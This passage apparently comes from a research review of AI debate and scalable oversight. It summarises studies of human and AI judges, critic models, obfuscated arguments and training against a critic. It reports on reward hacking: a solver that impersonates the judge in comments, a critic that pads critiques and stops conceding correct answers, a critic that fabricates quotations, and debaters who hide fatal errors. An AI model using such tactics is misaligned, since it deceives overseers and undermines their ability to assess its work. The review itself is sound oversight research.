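Two later studies tested people who started with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after they heard from a single adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known technologies. In the main debate condition, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although participants became more confident.

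This comparison is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so people who gave up their first choice and guessed would also have improved. The percentages imply a group of 92, which is too small to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

Two other groups also read debates individually before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across the three groups, it rose from about 48% to 59%. With more than 300 people, this is good evidence that the debates gave them useful information, though they still got about two in five answers wrong.

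AI judges of the same debates had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models had probably already learned many of these facts.

The small model's result fits the results in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). In its debates about questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often.

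### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed the handicap of making a model argue for an assigned side. One model solved a problem and argued for its answer. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge could see each problem in full.

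The score was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last column of the table covers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached a correct verdict. It gives the share in which the judge did its own checking, with the figure for a single adviser first and the figure for a critic second.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Judge checked for itself |
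|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many right answers as before. The judges therefore became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which plain justifications had not done in Cai and colleagues' experiments. But the size of the gain depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions to the judge, the first pair gained only 7.3 points.

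The critic helped only where it classified answers better than the judge did. Where it helped, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's own score. An overseer who already knew the critic was better could have done about as well by adopting its verdict and ignoring its reasons. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these causes from the general ability of the models.

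One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal rarely changed a verdict. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser did not help the judge as much as adding a critic, so the critic's benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read. Letting the judge question the debaters made no significant difference in a preliminary test.

These scores count a rejection as correct whatever the judge's reason. Recchia and colleagues point out in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight has paid much less attention to whether judges identify the real error.

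### Flaws that nobody can locate

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. When people debated physics questions in the experiments Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe in *Debate update*, the dishonest side could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a public challenge in code-breaking. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose a debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she would have to learn where the factors lie to say which. The dishonest debater can respond that there must be a mistake in the proof that the quick test works, also without saying where.

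Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a misleading one, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater repeats this many times to produce a large set of plausible claims, some of them false, from which almost anything follows.

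Checking a sample of the steps hardly helps a judge. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false and she checks 20 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it. An honest argument always passes the same check, so passing favors honesty by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The honest debater can insist that there is a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of the same length.

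*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that an obfuscated argument can force a draw if a debater loses whenever she can't identify a flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different rules. One debater breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the other gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The scoring is designed to make obfuscation a losing strategy. The result is theoretical, and UK AISI has called for experiments that try the method with people.

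The objection matters most for long arguments in which every step must be correct. A critic can often show that a program is wrong by giving a single input on which it fails, however long the program is. An expert's forecast or a safety assessment may have no such test. Even when the opponent can find a flaw, it may take too long to explain. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that take so long to rebut that the judge runs out of patience and goes with her first impression.

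### Training a model against its critic

A critic that helps a judge assess existing answers might stop helping once a model is trained to win the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and the critic's reward was the share of verdicts against the solver.

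Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while its verdicts became less accurate and the solver got fewer answers right. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers.

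More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that depends on stopping at the right moment is of little use.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic gradually stopped admitting when a solution was correct, despite instructions to admit it. If a critic always objects, its objection is no evidence that a solution is wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1) unless the judge can assess what the objection claims.

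Another test cast doubt on how easily judges recognise flaws. The researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, though the same model readily learned to classify solutions itself. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it judged, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the loss. Rebuttals may therefore matter in training with a weak judge, though Elasky and colleagues found they added little when judges assessed finished answers.

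*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by having debaters generate several arguments and keep the most successful one. Critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic raised it only slightly more.

### Reporting illegal posts

People can also use two-sided advice to make their own decisions. Under EU law, someone who reports an illegal post to an online platform has to explain why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 450 people in Germany a mock feed of 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law. Participants had to choose the relevant legal provision and write their reasons.

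One group had no AI help, another saw one suggested provision with a short justification, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each participant with AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on the other. The bad two-sided advice gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision that the bad one-sided advice recommended.

| Advice | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
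|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a justification | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

Two-sided advice made people much better at resisting the AI's errors. People did slightly worse with it when the AI was right, but that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, one-sided advice leads to more correct reports overall once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time, though people would still catch more of its mistakes with two-sided advice.

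The arguments may not be the only reason for the better results, because the one-sided version highlighted its suggested provision on the screen, while the two-sided version selected nothing in advance. The main accuracy tests compared the two kinds of advice only with each other, so they don't show how much either improved on unaided reporting.

Two trained raters scored the legal coverage, proportionality, depth and overall quality of participants' written reasons. None of these scores differed reliably between the three groups. According to the study's abstract, one-sided advice can make the reasons worse, but the detailed results don't show this. A supervisor who compared the groups by their written reasons would have missed a difference of 28 percentage points in how often they got the provision right when the AI was wrong.

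Overseers can therefore make better decisions without giving better explanations, as can the models they judge. The form may have hidden some differences in the explanations, because it required everyone to mark the legal elements and cite evidence. The result is also a comparison of whole groups, so within a group, people who gave better reasons may still have made better decisions.

### Testing the method on new cases

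An overseer can also directly test whether the model can carry out the method it has stated. If it has explained how to compare decimals, she can ask it to compare ten new pairs whose order she knows.

Suppose two models state the method equally well, but one applies it correctly 95% of the time and the other 60%. An overseer who doesn't know which model she is using should give the model's next answer a 78% chance of being right, and reading the explanation doesn't change that. If she then tests the model on ten cases, the chance rises to about 95% if it gets all ten right and falls to about 62% if it gets seven right.

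Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to test how someone applies a concept. Children's ability to recognise correct uses of the equal sign was a better sign of their skill than their ability to define the sign. But in Mancoridis and colleagues' simulation with language models, adding classification questions to a definition brought only modest gains.

Test cases also have to resemble the real task in length and format. Even well-chosen cases measure only how reliable the model is on a type of problem. They don't show which of its answers are wrong, though reading its working sometimes does. To set test cases, an overseer also needs problems of similar difficulty with known answers.

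People and AI judges can ask a model follow-up questions without knowing the correct answer, but the evidence that this helps is weak. The AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' preliminary test did not clearly benefit, and neither did the people who chatted with a model in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. UK AISI also lists it as an open question whether people tend to ask the most informative questions.

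Barnes and Christiano designed a stricter form of questioning to stop debaters from changing what they meant by an ambiguous statement. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a claim. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. This is hard to do with human debaters, who can't forget what has happened since, but a developer can easily restore a language model to an earlier point in a conversation.

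Questioning can expose a model that makes up its answers as it goes. But consistent answers would still not show that a claim is true, because a model that applies the same wrong rule every time will also answer consistently.

None of these experiments directly compares grading an explanation with setting new cases or asking questions, so they can't show how much better either alternative is than grading at predicting whether a particular answer is correct. A direct comparison would give overseers the same answers and the same amount of time, with each group using one of the three methods.
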